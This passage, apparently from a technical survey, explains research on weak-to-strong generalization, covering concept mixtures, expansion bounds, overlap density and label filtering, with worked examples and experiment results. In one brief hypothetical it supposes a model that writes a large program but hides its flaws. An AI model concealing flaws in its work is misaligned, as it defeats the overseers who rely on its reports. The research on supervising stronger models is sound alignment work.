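Real models learn more slowly from repeated examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B increasing numbers of examples of a persona. The probability that it answered as the persona followed the S-shaped curve that Bayesian updating predicts, but each additional example added less evidence than the one before. If the evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, for instance,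 it would take nine examples to reach a probability of 0.88.

### Results of the pirate experiment

Somerstep and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the student, with Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B as supervisors. Each supervisor answered 100 general questions under instructions to talk like a pirate. GPT-4 then graded the student's test answers for content and style on a scale from 1 to 10. The tests included 100-question versions of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. These are the scores with Falcon as supervisor:

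| Labels used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | MMLU content | MMLU style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.81 | 1.01 | 8.99 | 1.03 |
| Falcon's answers | 4.41 | 7.83 | 5.49 | 6.97 |
| Refined with in-context examples | 8.66 | 7.72 | 9.09 | 1.02 |
| Refined with "infer-and-respond" | 8.29 | 9.67 | 8.14 | 7.46 |

Training on Falcon's answers taught the style but halved the TruthfulQA content score. In-context refinement recovered nearly all of the content. Training on Llama's answers lowered the score less, to 6.77, and refinement raised it to 8.74.

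In-context refinement gave the student no pirate style on MMLU. The researchers attribute this to the difference between MMLU's exam questions and the training questions, so it is a failure of coverage. *Infer-and-respond* did better on MMLU. In this method, the strong model first describes the style of the weak answers in one sentence, then answers each question with that sentence as an instruction.

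The pirate task is a favourable case for the theory. GPT-3.5 can talk like a pirate on request, so the target is in the convex hull, and pirate style has little to do with factual accuracy. In a second task, Llama taught GPT-3.5 to explain science with analogies, which is harder to separate from understanding the science. In-context refinement kept the student's accuracy at 9.92 out of 10, but its score for analogies was only 2.36, compared with 9.28 after training on Llama's answers. Infer-and-respond scored 9.82 for accuracy and 9.86 for analogies.

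### When weak errors favour the wrong concept

The supervisor's errors cancel only if every concept is equally unlikely to produce them. Suppose the strong model also contains a careless pirate who makes facts up. A weak answer in pirate style with a wrong fact might favour the accurate pirate over the plain assistant by 4 to 1, and the careless pirate over the accurate pirate by 5 to 1.

| Weak examples in the prompt | Plain assistant | Accurate pirate | Careless pirate |
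|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

The accurate pirate is still in the hull, but more examples now make the result worse. Projection also becomes less accurate. If the careless pirate is at (4, 3) on the two scales, the closest point in the enlarged hull to the supervisor's (3, 3) is (3.36, 2.52), and the squared error rises from 1 to 6.76. A more capable student may well contain more of these unwanted concepts, including good imitations of its supervisor.

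Somerstep and colleagues prove that, when a supervisor makes systematic errors, in-context refinement settles on the wanted concept if the weak answers are closer to it, in average squared distance, than to any other concept. If the only concepts are the plain assistant and the accurate pirate, the supervisor at (3, 3) meets this condition, with a squared distance of 10 to the pirate and 18 to the plain assistant. Its factual error adds 9 to both distances, so even a much larger error would not change which concept is closer. A supervisor at (1, 3) would fail the condition because its style is too weak. If the careless pirate is added, at a squared distance of only 1, the supervisor at (3, 3) fails as well.

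The researchers ran into this problem in an experiment on how often a model writes about women in male-dominated jobs. The weak labels were biographies of 52 famous women with factual errors added. One described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a French botanist who had won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and another called the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen one of the "least recognized" marine biologists of her era. When the strong model had to infer the values behind these labels, it picked up toxic ones because the errors misrepresented the women's achievements.

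The researchers therefore skipped the inference and asked the strong model to improve each biography separately. Training GPT-3.5 on the corrupted biographies had lowered its accuracy score from 8.97 to 7.80, and training it on the improved ones brought the score to 9.03. The share of its stories about women was originally 71 percent, and it was 96 percent after training on the improved labels. But the strong model missed some errors. Its improved biography of Cohen again called her an aerospace engineer but still credited her with saving the crew of an invented ship.

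### The limits of refinement

In the 2024 analysis, the error from wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as the prompts include more examples. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error persists if the number of examples per prompt stays fixed while the number of refined questions grows. If the examples lead the strong model to answer as the pirate with probability 0.88, about 12 percent of the refined answers will be in plain style, whether there are a hundred or a million.

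Refinement can also distort a mixture that people want. Suppose they want 70 percent formal answers and 30 percent casual ones, and the strong model mistakes each style for the other 10 percent of the time. The refined answers will then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 percent formal.

They prove that plain fine-tuning also keeps some error with unlimited data, and they describe an idealised procedure that doesn't:

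1. Separate the strong model's outputs into concepts.
2. Separate the weak labels into concepts too, and measure how often each one occurs.
3. Match each of the supervisor's concepts to the closest concept in the strong model.
4. Combine the strong model's concepts in the supervisor's proportions.

The supervisor contributes only the proportions, so its factual errors never reach the strong model. This works if the data determine the concepts uniquely and each of the supervisor's concepts is closer to its own counterpart in the strong model than to any other concept there. Neither condition is easy to check for a real language model.

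The researchers tried a simple version with GPT-4o mini, assuming its outputs mixed a wanted and an unwanted persona. They grouped the outputs into clusters and fine-tuned the model on the cluster closest to the weak answers. The model learned the wanted persona without losing accuracy, whereas plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy and refinement transferred the persona only partly. But separating two obvious personas is far easier than separating honest answers from persuasive ones.

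### How much must pretraining provide?

In the hull model, training can only mix finished behaviours. Real fine-tuning also changes the student's features, so the student might not need to start with the wanted behaviour already finished. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a reward model whose true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task. Each part depends on a single direction in the input space. In their experiment, this space has 1,024 dimensions. Pretraining has narrowed the target task's direction to a 128-dimensional subspace, and the student has to find the exact direction within it.

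The supervisor is a small network that approximately represents the direction for the target task and contains no information about the other task. The student trains on the supervisor's scores for inputs drawn mostly from the 128-dimensional subspace. After 10,000 steps, the target-task neurons with suitable starting points had an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect. The neurons for the other task kept an alignment of about 1.0 with theirs.

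Awano and Suzuki also fine-tuned the same student on correct labels, with inputs from all 1,024 dimensions. After 20 million steps, the student had not finished learning the target direction. By then, neurons for the other task had moved to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction, so the student was forgetting that task before it had learned the target one. The two runs used different inputs, and the researchers transformed the supervisor's scores in a way that made the direction easier to find, so the results don't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

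In this analysis, weak supervision draws out a feature that the student had only partly located, but the supervisor's own error limits the guarantee for the student's alignment. The student surpasses its supervisor by keeping abilities the supervisor never had, which is a weaker result than doing the supervisor's task better. Even those abilities may not last, because the proof covers only the network's first layer. The usual next step, fitting the output layer to the weak labels, would push the weights for the other tasks towards zero.

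Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined students that start with much less. In their model, a student with random starting weights points almost at a right angle to the correct direction. If the target function is hard enough and the number of labels grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, the student learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. Pretraining helps by starting the student close enough to the correct direction for the training signal to pull it closer. The theory guarantees this only if the student starts within a small angle of that direction, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the network's activation function. In simulations, it worked from up to about 50 degrees away.

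They then took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different stages of pretraining, and trained a last layer on each using preference labels from a smaller model. Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones improved and then levelled off. On harmlessness data, the student's accuracy closely followed how well a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's features, could detect the concept in the snapshot (R² of about 0.90). This correlation is partly a result of the setup, because the student was itself a linear layer on the same frozen features.

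In some settings, such as random-feature networks, a student can beat its supervisor without pretraining. Yao and colleagues accept this and argue only that pretraining is central for language models.

### Behaviour outside the hull

Suppose people want more pirate style than the strong model's pirate has, say (6, 0) on the two scales. The hull of the plain assistant and the accurate pirate ends at (4, 0), so projection and refinement leave a squared error of at least 4 with any number of weak labels. A supervisor at (6, 1) would have a squared error of 1, and projecting its labels onto the hull would make them worse. Plain fine-tuning on this supervisor's labels could move the strong model outside the hull, but the supervisor would first have to demonstrate the behaviour.

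Superhuman behaviour can lie inside the hull. The concepts' probabilities can vary by prompt, so a student could answer chemistry questions as its best chemist would and legal questions as its best lawyer would. It would then know more than any one person, even though each answer came from a human-like concept. The hull model also allows the strong model's concepts themselves to be superhuman.

For any single prompt, though, a mixture of concepts cannot make an answer more likely than the most favourable concept does. If the best concept produces a correct proof 1 percent of the time, the mixture cannot produce one more often than that, however the concepts are weighted.

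Mixing concepts also doesn't combine their strengths. Suppose a model following one concept is honest but can't write a million-line program, while a model following another can write the program but hides its flaws. An equal mixture follows each concept half the time, so it never both writes the program and honestly reports the flaws. To do both, the strong model needs a single concept that has both qualities. If it learned honesty mainly from human authors, its honest concept may be limited to their level of ability.

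Somerstep and colleagues say that their 2024 model doesn't cover the transfer of objective skills from a weaker model to a stronger one. In their 2025 paper, they tested such transfer with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from the weaker models' solutions. Refinement worked better, and training on solutions from the more capable GPT-4o worked better still. GPT-4o's solutions may have given the student new abilities or just drawn out more of those it already had. Either way, the best labels came from a stronger supervisor, which is not available when the student is the most capable model.

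## How many of the inputs must the weak labels cover, and which labels should be kept?

Even if a strong model already contains the wanted behaviour, it trains only on the inputs its supervisor labels, and some of those labels will be wrong. Lang and colleagues worked out when a model trained on such labels corrects the wrong ones and generalises to unlabelled inputs. In their theory, the result depends on how similar the labelled inputs are to the rest, and there is no minimum share that the supervisor must label. An earlier theory of self-training, adapted to this setting, would require labels for at least two-thirds of the inputs.

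### How neighbours overrule a wrong label

In this example, five negative film reviews paraphrase one another. The supervisor is again the keyword rule, which looks only for "incredible" (positive) and "horrible" (negative).

| Review | Keyword | Weak label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "incredible", as in "an incredible burden" | Positive (wrong) |
| 2, 3 and 4 | "horrible" | Negative |
| 5 | Neither | None |

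A student that counts words can match all four labels, but one that gives paraphrases the same answer must call all five reviews positive, which contradicts three labels, or all five negative, which contradicts one. Calling them all negative fits the labels better, so training leads this student to correct the label on review 1 and to label review 5 correctly.

In the general theory, the *covered set* S contains the inputs that have a weak label, and T contains the rest. The theory applies to one true class at a time, here the negative reviews. The share of wrong labels within S is α (1/4 in the example). Each input x has a neighbourhood N(x), a set of similar inputs such as its paraphrases.

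A student f is *η-robust* at x if its answer on a random neighbour of x differs from its answer on x with probability at most η.

*Expansion* means that large groups of inputs in one set have many neighbours in another. A set B expands to a set A, with constants c and q, if every subset U that makes up more than a share q of B satisfies

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

For example, if U is half of B, its neighbours must make up more than c/2 of A. In the table, any group of correctly labelled reviews has the one wrongly labelled review as a neighbour, so c can be anything below 1 and q can be 0. The condition has to hold only for groups of right or wrong answers that some student in the class could produce, so it depends on both the student's representation and the data.

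### The two bounds

Let d be the share of weak labels that the student contradicts, and let ρ and ρ′ be the shares of S and T on which it is not robust. If the correctly labelled part of S expands to the wrongly labelled part, then

error on S ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c) + ρ · 2α/(1 − 2α)

If T expands to both parts of S, then

error on T ≤ max(q, (d − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))) + ρ′ · (1 + α/(1 − 2α))

Both bounds assume α < 1/2. The first also requires that q < ¾(1 − 2α) and that the student contradicts the weak label or fails to be robust on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of S. The second requires d + ρ′ < c(1 − q − α).

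In the example, the student that calls every review negative is robust everywhere and disagrees with one of the four weak labels. With c close to 1, the first bound is about 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. One mistake on the four covered reviews would be an error of 0.25, so the student can't have made any. The second bound is close to zero, so the student is right about review 5 as well. A student that copied all four labels would have d = 0, but it wouldn't be robust at any covered review, because each has a neighbour with a different label.

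The second bound works because a robust student that gets a group of unlabelled inputs wrong must also get their labelled neighbours wrong. It would then contradict many correct labels, so it could not fit the labels well.

Lang and colleagues' bounds also cover students that are consistent only on average, whereas earlier theories of this kind required identical answers across almost every neighbourhood. If a student answers an input and a random neighbour differently 2 percent of the time, at most 0.02/0.2 = 10 percent of inputs have more than a 20 percent chance of such a difference. The bounds then hold with η = 0.2, provided the expansion does not depend on a few rare links between neighbours.

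### When neighbours don't help

Suppose reviews 2 and 3 had also used "incredible". Three of the four labels would be wrong, and the student would predict the wrong label even for the review that was labelled correctly. The student therefore learns errors that fill a neighbourhood, even if the supervisor is accurate on average. Reviewers who complain of "an incredible waste of money" could form such a neighbourhood, and the student would learn to classify them all as satisfied.

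A group of inputs with no labelled neighbour is a different problem, because the weak labels don't constrain the student's predictions there. If no review of silent films uses either keyword or resembles a review that does, the student can call all those reviews positive without contradicting any label. The constant q allows for small groups like this, but the second bound is always at least q.

Similarly worded inputs can also have different correct answers. "I would see it again" and "I wouldn't see it again" differ by one word, and a student that treats them alike gets one of them wrong. The neighbourhoods have to group inputs by meaning, and whether they do again depends on the student's representation.

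### A rule that labels 6 percent of reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the keyword rule on 50,000 film reviews from IMDb, half for training and half for testing. The rule covers only 6 percent of them. One student counted words. The other was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. These are their accuracies in percent:

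| Test reviews | Share of test set | Keyword rule | Word-counting student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, covered | 4 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Positive, covered | 2 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Negative, uncovered | 46 | no label | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Positive, uncovered | 48 | no label | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All | 100 | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |

The word-counting student copied the rule and labeled all other reviews negative. The SentenceBERT student came within 8 points of the 89.4 percent it reached with correct labels for the whole training set. So 6 percent coverage can be enough, depending on how the student represents the text.

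The researchers also estimated the expansion, c, using a paraphrasing model to generate neighbours and GPT-4 to insert the right keyword. For negative reviews, c was 0.85 and the bound on the student's error was 5 percent, compared with the rule's error of 11 percent. The student's worst error over five training runs was 4 percent. For positive reviews, c was only 0.50, and the bound of 37 percent and the student's worst error of 35 percent were both higher than the rule's 33 percent. The bound was therefore below the rule's error only for the class where the student improved on the rule. On uncovered reviews the bounds were looser, at 37 percent for negative reviews and 33 percent for positive ones, while the worst errors were 16 and 29 percent.

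These figures are estimates rather than guarantees. The calculation left out the robustness terms, and five training runs may miss the group of inputs with the worst expansion. The check also relied on a classifier trained on correct labels to confirm that paraphrases kept their meaning.

### Inputs with an easy and a hard pattern

The keyword rule could teach the student something because most reviews with a keyword also contain other praise or criticism. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* that weak-to-strong generalization depends on such inputs. They distinguish easy patterns, which both the weak and strong models can use, from hard patterns, which only the strong model can use. An input with both kinds of pattern is an *overlap* point, and the share of inputs that are overlap points is the *overlap density*.

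A review that consists only of "Incredible!" has just the easy pattern, so its label is reliable but teaches the student nothing new. A review that praises the film more subtly has just the hard pattern, and a weak model's label for it is little better than a guess. A review with both patterns gets a reliable label because of the keyword, and the student can learn from that label to recognise subtler praise, even in reviews without the keyword.

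Shin and colleagues adapt the first expansion bound to inputs that have only the hard pattern. Let ε be the supervisor's error rate on these inputs and d the share of them on which the student disagrees with the supervisor. If the student is robust and agrees with all the correct labels on overlap points, its error on the hard inputs is at most d + ε − 2cε. With ε = 0.4, d = 0.4 and c = 0.9, the bound is 0.08, a fifth of the supervisor's error. The overlap density determines how many usable examples of the hard pattern the student gets, but it does not appear in the bound.

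Nobody labels real inputs as easy or hard, so Shin and colleagues estimate the overlap in two steps:

1. Sort the inputs by the weak model's confidence and look for a point where the scores shift. Treat the inputs below it as having only the hard pattern.
2. Compare each remaining input with those hard ones, using the similarity of their representations in a neural network's last layer. Treat the most similar inputs as overlap points and the others as easy.

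The method needs no correct labels. It found about 3,850 overlap points among 5,000 Amazon reviews, but only about 660 among 5,000 examples from PAWS, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases.

The researchers then used labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B to train a last layer on Llama 3 8B for 19 language datasets. For each dataset, they varied the share of overlap points from 0 to 100 percent while keeping the amount of training data constant. The student's accuracy generally rose with that share. It approached the ceiling on some datasets, but the student did worse than its supervisor on others, where overlap points were rare or hard to detect. In a synthetic version, where they knew which inputs had which pattern, most of the improvement came on inputs with only the hard pattern, as the theory predicts.

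They also used the overlap estimate to decide where to collect more data. Their algorithm samples from several sources, and increasingly from the one with the highest score, which is the estimated overlap plus a bonus for sources it has rarely sampled. To test it, they built one source with 90 percent overlap and another with 10 percent, using the same detector that the algorithm relies on. The algorithm beat random sampling on some datasets, including Amazon reviews, but not on all of them. Because the sources were built with the same detector, the test shows that the algorithm can find the better source, but not that the detector correctly identifies which inputs overlap.

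### Three ways to choose labels

Overlap detection chooses inputs. Other methods try to judge whether each label is correct:

- Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, filter labels by how consistently the supervisor gives the same answer.
- Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replace weak labels with the student's own answers where the student probably knows better. (This is Hao Lang, not the Hunter Lang of the expansion theory.)
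- Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to recognise correct labels from the supervisor's internal activity.

| Method | Evidence | Decision | PGR without the method → with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage filtering | Ten sampled answers per question | Keep the most common answer if it is common enough, then let the student relabel the rest | 7% → 121% (GSM8K), 36% → 121% (MATH), with Llama 3 |
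| Selective supervision | The student's estimate of whether it knows the answer | Use the student's label above a threshold, and an adjusted weak label below it | 45% → 71% (SciQ), 18% → 41% (BoolQ), 21% → 45% (CosmosQA), with Qwen |
| Trust functions | The supervisor's last-layer activity at the end of its answer | Keep the labels with the highest scores | 83% → 99% (OLMo 2), 97% → 100% (Qwen3), averaged over five question sets |

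The rows are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differ. However, the two-stage and selective methods were both tested with Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B on science questions from SciQ. The two-stage method reached 89.7 percent accuracy and selective supervision reached 90.6 percent, but selective supervision also used correct answers to another set of science questions.

Two-stage filtering selects labels first from the supervisor and then from the student. The supervisor answers each maths question ten times with step-by-step reasoning. If seven answers agree, its confidence is 70 percent. The student trains on the supervisor's answers to questions where that confidence is above a threshold. It then answers the discarded questions itself and keeps the answers that pass a similar test. Finally, the original strong model trains on both sets of answers.

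The PGRs above 100 percent are partly due to small gaps between the supervisor's score and the ceiling model's. On GSM8K, the Llama supervisor scored 74.8 percent and the ceiling model 80.4 percent, so a student that scored 81.5 percent has a PGR of 121 percent even though it beat the ceiling by only about one point. These PGRs are also the best from many combinations of thresholds, and finding the best combination requires knowing the correct answers. With a DeepSeek student, the best combination's PGR fell from 127 percent on 500 MATH questions to 107 percent when Shi and colleagues used the full test set of 5,000.

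In selective supervision, the researchers let the strong model answer questions from ARC, a set of science exams with known answers, and trained it to predict which of its answers were correct. On new questions, the strong model uses its own label if it estimates at least an 80 percent chance of being right. Otherwise it mixes the weak label, weighted at 90 percent, with an average over similar questions, weighted at 10 percent. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the average is 0.9, the new label is 0.45. The averaging is a mild version of the agreement between neighbours in the expansion theory, since a 10 percent weight is too small to overrule a confident label.

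The choice of labels accounts for only part of the gain. When Lang, Huang and Li trained the student on the ARC task but kept all the weak labels, PGR on SciQ rose from 45 to 64 percent. Letting the student replace labels raised it to 67 percent, and smoothing the remaining weak labels raised it to 71. Replacing labels added 5 points on BoolQ and 8 on CosmosQA.

The student's estimate of its own knowledge also transfers unevenly. With an estimator trained on ARC, a question the student could answer scored higher than one it couldn't 89 percent of the time on SciQ, but only 48 percent of the time on the maths problems in GSM8K, where guessing would give 50 percent. Training the estimator on GSM8K itself raised the GSM8K figure only to 69 percent. So the method may fail on the unfamiliar, difficult tasks for which people would want it.

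**Trust functions.** Training a trust function also requires correct labels, but these can come from a different dataset with the same format. For general-knowledge questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the function on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice sets. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, about 98 percent of the labels the trust function kept were correct. Trust functions transferred poorly between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

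The researchers measure "recovery" from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. This gives a better idea of what the labels contributed, because the strong models were good at these tasks before any training. Qwen3-14B started at 79.4 percent, while its supervisor scored 52.6 percent and the ceiling was 87.0 percent, so the untrained student would already have a PGR of 78 percent. With OLMo 2 models of 1 and 13 billion parameters, recovery was 12 percent for randomly chosen weak labels and 96 percent for labels chosen by the trust function.

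The advantage was smaller in maths. With Qwen3-1.7B supervising Qwen3-8B, the student scored 26.6 percent on problems from the AIME competition, compared with 26.0 percent when trained on random weak labels and 27.4 percent when trained on correct ones. In chess, the result depended on the model family. The largest Qwen3 student scored 44.1 percent, compared with 39.9 percent for a student trained on correct moves, but the largest OLMo 2 student scored 41.5 percent, compared with 54.5 percent for one trained on correct moves.

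A trust function still needs a cutoff. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest setting it with a small sample of correct labels from the target task. If n sampled labels pass a given cutoff and a share r of them are wrong, the true share of wrong labels is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

r + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

With r = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.14 for 150 labels and 0.09 for 600. The guarantee applies to a cutoff fixed in advance, and it is weaker if someone tries many cutoffs and chooses the most lenient one that passes. When the researchers set a limit of 10 percent wrong labels in their test, they kept 16 percent of the data.

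### What a strict filter throws away

The labels a supervisor is least sure of are mostly for hard questions. In the two-stage experiments, stricter filters always made the labels more accurate, but beyond some point they made the student worse. With Llama 3 on MATH, a threshold of 70 percent agreement raised PGR from 36 to 113 percent. Requiring all ten answers to agree lowered it to −13 percent, so the student did worse than its supervisor. With DeepSeek, the best threshold was 30 percent. PGR was 66 percent without a filter and 7 percent with a threshold of 90 percent.

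As the Llama filter became stricter, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8 to 4.3 percent. A stricter filter also leaves fewer examples, which may explain part of the damage.

The expansion bounds show how more accurate labels can give a worse student. Suppose 20 percent of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 20 percent of all labels, and c is 0.8. If the student is robust and q is 0, the bound on its error for unlabelled inputs is (0.2 − 0.16)/(0.8 × 0.6), or about 8 percent. Suppose a filter then reduces both the wrong labels and the student's disagreement to 5 percent, but removes so many hard questions that c falls to 0.1. The bound rises to (0.05 − 0.005)/(0.1 × 0.9), or 50 percent.

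This seems to conflict with the overlap theory, in which the labels are too poor to be useful on inputs with only a hard pattern. But a strict confidence filter may also remove many overlap points, since a supervisor can be only moderately confident about a question that is partly hard. A filter that also checked for similarity to the hard questions would be more likely to keep the overlap points.

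Trust functions also favour easy examples. In chess, they selected puzzles with lower difficulty ratings, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on randomly chosen weak labels with the same mix of ratings. This raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 22.1 to 24.8 percent, close to the 25.4 percent it reached with the trust function. It lowered a 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 38.1 to 35.9 percent, while the trust function raised it to 44.1 percent. An easier mix seems to help small students and slightly hurt large ones, so the large ones gained from the trust function for other reasons.

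The choice of puzzles may be one reason. When the researchers kept the trust function's selection but corrected the few moves that the dataset counted as wrong, the largest student still scored 43.6 percent, well above the 39.9 percent it reached with correct moves for other puzzles. So the trust function's success against "correct labels" does not mean that weak labels are better than correct ones.

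The two-stage method tries to recover the hard questions by having the student relabel them. With Llama 3 on GSM8K and a first threshold of 60 percent, this raised accuracy from 80.1 to 81.5 percent. Adding the student's answers without a second filter lowered it to 78.8 percent. The method therefore depends on the student being more consistent when it is right than when it is wrong.

That is plausible in arithmetic, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. It is less plausible for questions about what people want, where a student with the wrong aim could give the same unwanted answer every time. Selective supervision has the same weakness, because it lets the student overrule its supervisor. The supervisor then influences the answers to the hardest questions only indirectly, through what the student learned from the easier ones.

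## Which features can the supervisor lack?

Careful selection can remove wrong labels, but it can't add a feature that the supervisor lacks. A supervisor can use a feature that it shouldn't, such as handwriting in the essay example, or it can lack one that it needs. The student may filter out the wrong feature, but if the supervisor lacks a necessary one, the student usually lacks it too.

### A wrong feature and a missing one

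Suppose the correct grade for an essay is 0.8 x1 + 0.6 x2, where x1 is again the quality of the writing and x2 is the accuracy of its facts. The supervisor can't check facts, and its only feature is still the blend 0.8 x1 + 0.6 u, where u is the neatness of the handwriting. The variables x1, x2 and u are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The student has features for x1 and x2 but not for u.

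The supervisor's best multiplier is now 0.64, so its grades are 0.512 x1 + 0.384 u. The closest the student can get to them is 0.512 x1. Their errors break down as follows:

| Source of error | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Too little weight on x1 | 0.0829 | 0.0829 |
| Use of handwriting (u) | 0.1475 | 0 |
| No use of factual accuracy (x2) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.5904 | 0.4429 |

The student filters out the handwriting but learns everything else in the weak labels. It could represent the correct grade exactly, but the weak labels don't depend on the facts (x2), so the best fit gives x2 a weight of zero. More weak labels only add evidence that the facts don't affect the grade.

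The supervisor's total error therefore doesn't determine the student's. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 and only the direction of the errors differs. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the larger error lies in a direction that the student can represent.

### What can restore the missing feature

The student can learn x2 from other labels. Suppose a second supervisor checks only facts and gives grades of 0.6 x2. A student trained on the sum of the two supervisors' grades learns 0.512 x1 + 0.6 x2, and its error falls to 0.0829. Averaging the grades would help much less, with an error of 0.386, because it halves both weights. A small set of correct grades could also work, since the student has only one weight left to find.

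A prior that ties the features together can also help. Suppose pretraining has left the student with one feature for good essays, 0.8 x1 + 0.6 x2, and it can't adjust the two parts separately. Because the labels depend on x1, the student learns to use this feature, which also includes x2. It learns to give 0.4096 times the correct grade, with an error of 0.349. Its grades are too close to the average, but they rank every essay correctly.

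Linking the features wrongly hurts the student in the same way. If the student's single feature were 0.8 x1 − 0.6 x2, which links good writing to bad facts, training on the same labels would give an error of 0.938, much higher than the supervisor's.

The student may also already use x2 before training on the weak labels. Suppose it starts with the correct weight of 0.6 on x2 and no weight on x1, and gradient descent moves both weights towards the weak labels' weights at the same rate. The error starts at 0.64, falls to 0.37 when the weights are about two-thirds of the way there, and then rises to 0.443 as the student loses its weight on x2. Training therefore has to stop early for the student to keep using x2, which the supervisor lacks.

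Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result of this kind for two-layer networks. Their target combines an easy part that is specific to the task with a hard part that many tasks share and the supervisor can't learn. They analyze a single gradient step on the first layer and show that a student that learned the hard part in pretraining can learn the easy part from the weak labels without losing the hard part. Awano and Suzuki present their result about preserved features as a theoretical reason for early stopping.

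### Which of the supervisor's mistakes reach the student

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives a general formula for inherited error. In its model, both networks have fixed representations, and training fits a linear function on top of them with a penalty on large weights. Each representation has a principal part, which behaves the same way in the training sample as in the whole population, and a remainder, which has little effect on new inputs.

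Let y be the list of correct labels for the student's n training inputs. The matrix P_w extracts from any such list the part that the supervisor can express with its principal features, and P_s does the same for the student. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. When the sample is large, the mean squared difference between the predictions of the student and those of the ceiling model is approximately

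‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. I − P_w removes what the supervisor can learn from the correct labels, which leaves its mistakes. P_s then keeps the part of those mistakes that the student can express. In the essay example, the supervisor's mistake is 0.288 x1 + 0.6 x2 − 0.384 u. The student can express the first two terms, and the average square of their sum is 0.4429, which equals the student's error.

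When the supervisor has better features, I − P_w is smaller, so fewer mistakes can reach the student. The formula also implies that a student with more features can inherit more mistakes. Xue and colleagues found that the size of P_s(I − P_w) tracked students' errors in experiments with real models, even when they fine-tuned every weight, so this quantity may also help in choosing supervisors.

In their own worked example, the student's main feature is the correct answer y, and the supervisor's is √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ, where ζ is noise. The supervisor's error is 1 − η and the student's is (1 − η)². With η = 0.6, these are 0.4 and 0.16. The essay grader with a single tied feature follows the same formula with η = 0.64² = 0.4096, which gives a student error of 0.5904², or about 0.349. So the effect of a missing feature depends on whether the student stores it separately or as part of something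 the supervisor does convey.

In this example of *benign overfitting*, the student fits the weak labels almost perfectly and still beats the supervisor. Both models also have very many noise features, and the student uses them to memorise the supervisor's mistakes on the training inputs. A new input has a different pattern of noise, so the memorised mistakes hardly affect the student's answer.

This result is consistent with the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues, under which a student that matches its supervisor gains nothing. The theorem measures misfit over all inputs, while the student here matches its supervisor only on the training inputs. On new inputs with η = 0.6, the misfit and the gain are both 0.24.

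### Two routes to the same answer

Some of a supervisor's mistakes come from noise in its own training data. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model from one example at a time. They bound the student's error by a sum of three terms: a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on by the supervisor, and the student's own training error. The student can filter out the noise and recover roughly the best function that the supervisor's features allow, but that function still lacks any feature the supervisor lacks.

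*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where noise is the main problem and both models have suitable features. In its example, the task is to identify a car's make, and the supervisor uses the design of the body while the student uses the logo. If a few mislabelled training photos cause the supervisor to misjudge certain body shapes, its mistakes have almost nothing to do with logos, so they act like random errors in the student's training and average out.

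They measure the complexity of each representation by its *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions that its features span. Call this d_w for the supervisor and d_s for the student. The *correlation dimension* k measures how much the two sets of directions overlap, from 0 to the smaller of d_w and d_s. The supervisor trains on n labels with noise of variance σ², and the student on N weak labels. If the features are Gaussian, the parts of their errors due to noise are

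supervisor: σ² d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ² [k + (d_s/N)(d_w − k)] / (n − d_w − 1)

The student copies the supervisor's noise in the k shared directions no matter how many weak labels it gets, but in the other directions the noise shrinks as the number of weak labels, N, grows. With d_w = 200, d_s = 100 and N = 1,000, the student ends up with 14.5 percent of the supervisor's noise when k = 10 and 50.5 percent when k = 90.

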